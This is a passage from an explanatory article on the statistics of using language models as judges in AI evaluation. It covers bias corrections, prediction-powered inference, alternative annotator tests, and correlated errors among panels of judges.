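This works only because each model has its own error rates. Measuring the judge once and reusing the result would take less work, and Lee and colleagues show that this is valid if the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct. If that assumption fails, the correction can make the comparison less accurate. Using the average $q_0$ of 0.94 for both models in the example would increase the false gain from 2.4 points to 2.7, because the correction divides the difference in scores by *J*. With a weak judge, the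 increase is much larger. Fiedler found that a shared correction ranked the wrong model ahead with high confidence on the MMLU-Pro biology questions.

Separate corrections need many human labels. With 200 human-labeled answers from each model in the example, uncertainty about the judge's error rates alone would give the corrected gain a margin of about ±5 points. Labeling 800 from each would reduce that margin only to about ±2.5 points.

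### Combining a small human sample with many verdicts

Another approach uses the judge for all the answers and a small human sample to estimate how far off it is. Statisticians call it prediction-powered inference, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies it to AI evaluation. For a gain, it could go like this:

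1. The judge grades both models on all 1,000 questions and puts the new model 2.4 points ahead.
2. People grade both models' answers to 200 questions drawn at random. They put the new model 0.5 points ahead on these.
3. On the same 200 questions, the judge had put the new model 3.0 points ahead, so it overstated the gain by 2.5 points.
4. Subtracting this from the judge's gain on all the questions leaves 2.4 − 2.5 = −0.1 points.

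In symbols, with *G* for the gain, the estimate is

$$\hat G = G_{\text{people, sample}} + \lambda\,(G_{\text{judge, all}} - G_{\text{judge, sample}})$$

Here *λ* is 1. A refined version chooses the *λ* that makes the estimate most precise, so a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the human ones gets almost no weight. In Fiedler's simulations, confidence intervals from this version contained the true gain about as often as they should, even when the judge was poor or treated the models differently.

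The judge saves more human grading when it makes fewer errors. Suppose exactly one of the two models is correct on 200 of the 1,000 questions, and the judge's errors on the two models' answers are unrelated. If people graded 200 questions, the margin of error on the gain would be about 5.5 points without the judge and about 4.1 with it. To reach a margin of 2.5 points, people would have to grade about 550 questions without the judge and about 410 with it.

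Researchers often have far fewer labels than that. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested such corrections on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 10% of the votes, or fewer than 50 per pair of models, to measure the judge's errors. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2025 that when the model under test is as capable as the judge, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

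The questions that people grade have to be chosen at random. If people graded only the questions on which the judge gave the two models different verdicts, as they would with fixed yes/no labels, they would miss cases where the judge passed both answers but only the old model's was correct.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a language model can take the place of a human annotator. Their test needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items:

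1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, count how many of the remaining annotators gave the same label as this person, and how many gave the same label as the language model.
2. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the model matched the others at least as well as the person did, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the person did at least as well as the model.
3. Test the null hypothesis $\rho^f \le \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance *ε* reflects the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
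4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

They tried six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets that ranged from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench or SummEval, a collection of graded summaries, when given plain instructions and no examples. Adding four examples to the prompt let two models pass on SummEval.

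*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to datasets in which different people labelled different items. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the language model's label, and recomputes Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the swap raises disagreement by no more than about 10%, after allowing for sampling error. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of model-dataset pairs when they reasoned before answering, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. On CIFAR-10H, a set of images with known labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

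These tests are more informative than a fixed threshold for kappa because they compare the judge with the people it would replace. But they don't check whether the judge treats two models alike. The judge in the example gives the right verdict on about 94% of answers, so it would very probably pass against annotators who are wrong 5% of the time, and it would still produce the false gain. The tests also reward a judge for repeating the annotators' mistakes. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the labels are categories, the best possible judge under their test always gives the annotators' majority label, whether or not that label is right.

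### Whose labels the judge matches

A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people. Jha compared three judges with the crowd workers and experts in MultiPref, and all three agreed more often with the crowd majority:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
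| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

These figures cover only the items on which each judge's verdict stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. Across all items, the differences shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges they might be zero. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned from crowd workers' preferences during training, but could not test this.

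If a language-model judge does lean towards crowd workers' preferences, a developer who validates it against crowd workers will get a higher agreement figure than one who uses experts. The judge may also give higher scores to a new model whose answers appeal to crowd workers, even if experts would see no gain.

### Panels of judges

Some developers use several judges and take a majority vote, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine judges from seven model families. The judges classified 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority label of 100 people.

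Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated and used a formula from survey sampling to convert this into a number of independent votes. With *k* judges and an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

At that level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

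All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 29 of these, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, the error rate on unanimous items would have been about 0.02%. The panel was right on 72.0% of all items, barely more than its best member (71.8%). On two similar datasets, it did worse than its best member by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

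Kohli drew the items from collections that researchers had built to study human disagreement, so some of the errors may be reasonable minority readings. But the pattern held on RewardBench, which has definite right answers. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 votes there, and the panel scored 92.7% while its best member scored 95.5%. Finding the best member takes human labels, so a panel may still be safer than one judge chosen without them.

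Choosing judges from different companies helps only a little. In Kohli's data, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gorbett and colleagues explain why a lower correlation may not achieve much. If two judges wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false statements, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, they both accept a share of

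$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two judges each wrongly accept 10% of false statements. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of the false statements. In tests of 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity and found an average correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. At those correlations, both judges would accept 4.2% of the false statements if they came from the same family and 3.3% if they came from different families. Replacing one of the same-family judges with one that wrongly accepts only 5% would help more than switching families, reducing the 4.2% to about 2.9% at the same correlation.

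A panel can reproduce the false gain from the single-judge example. If most of its members are more lenient with the new model's wrong answers, the majority vote will be too, and high agreement among the members won't reveal that leniency. Human graders also share errors, but less so in Kohli's data, where ten human labels were equivalent to about four to six independent votes.
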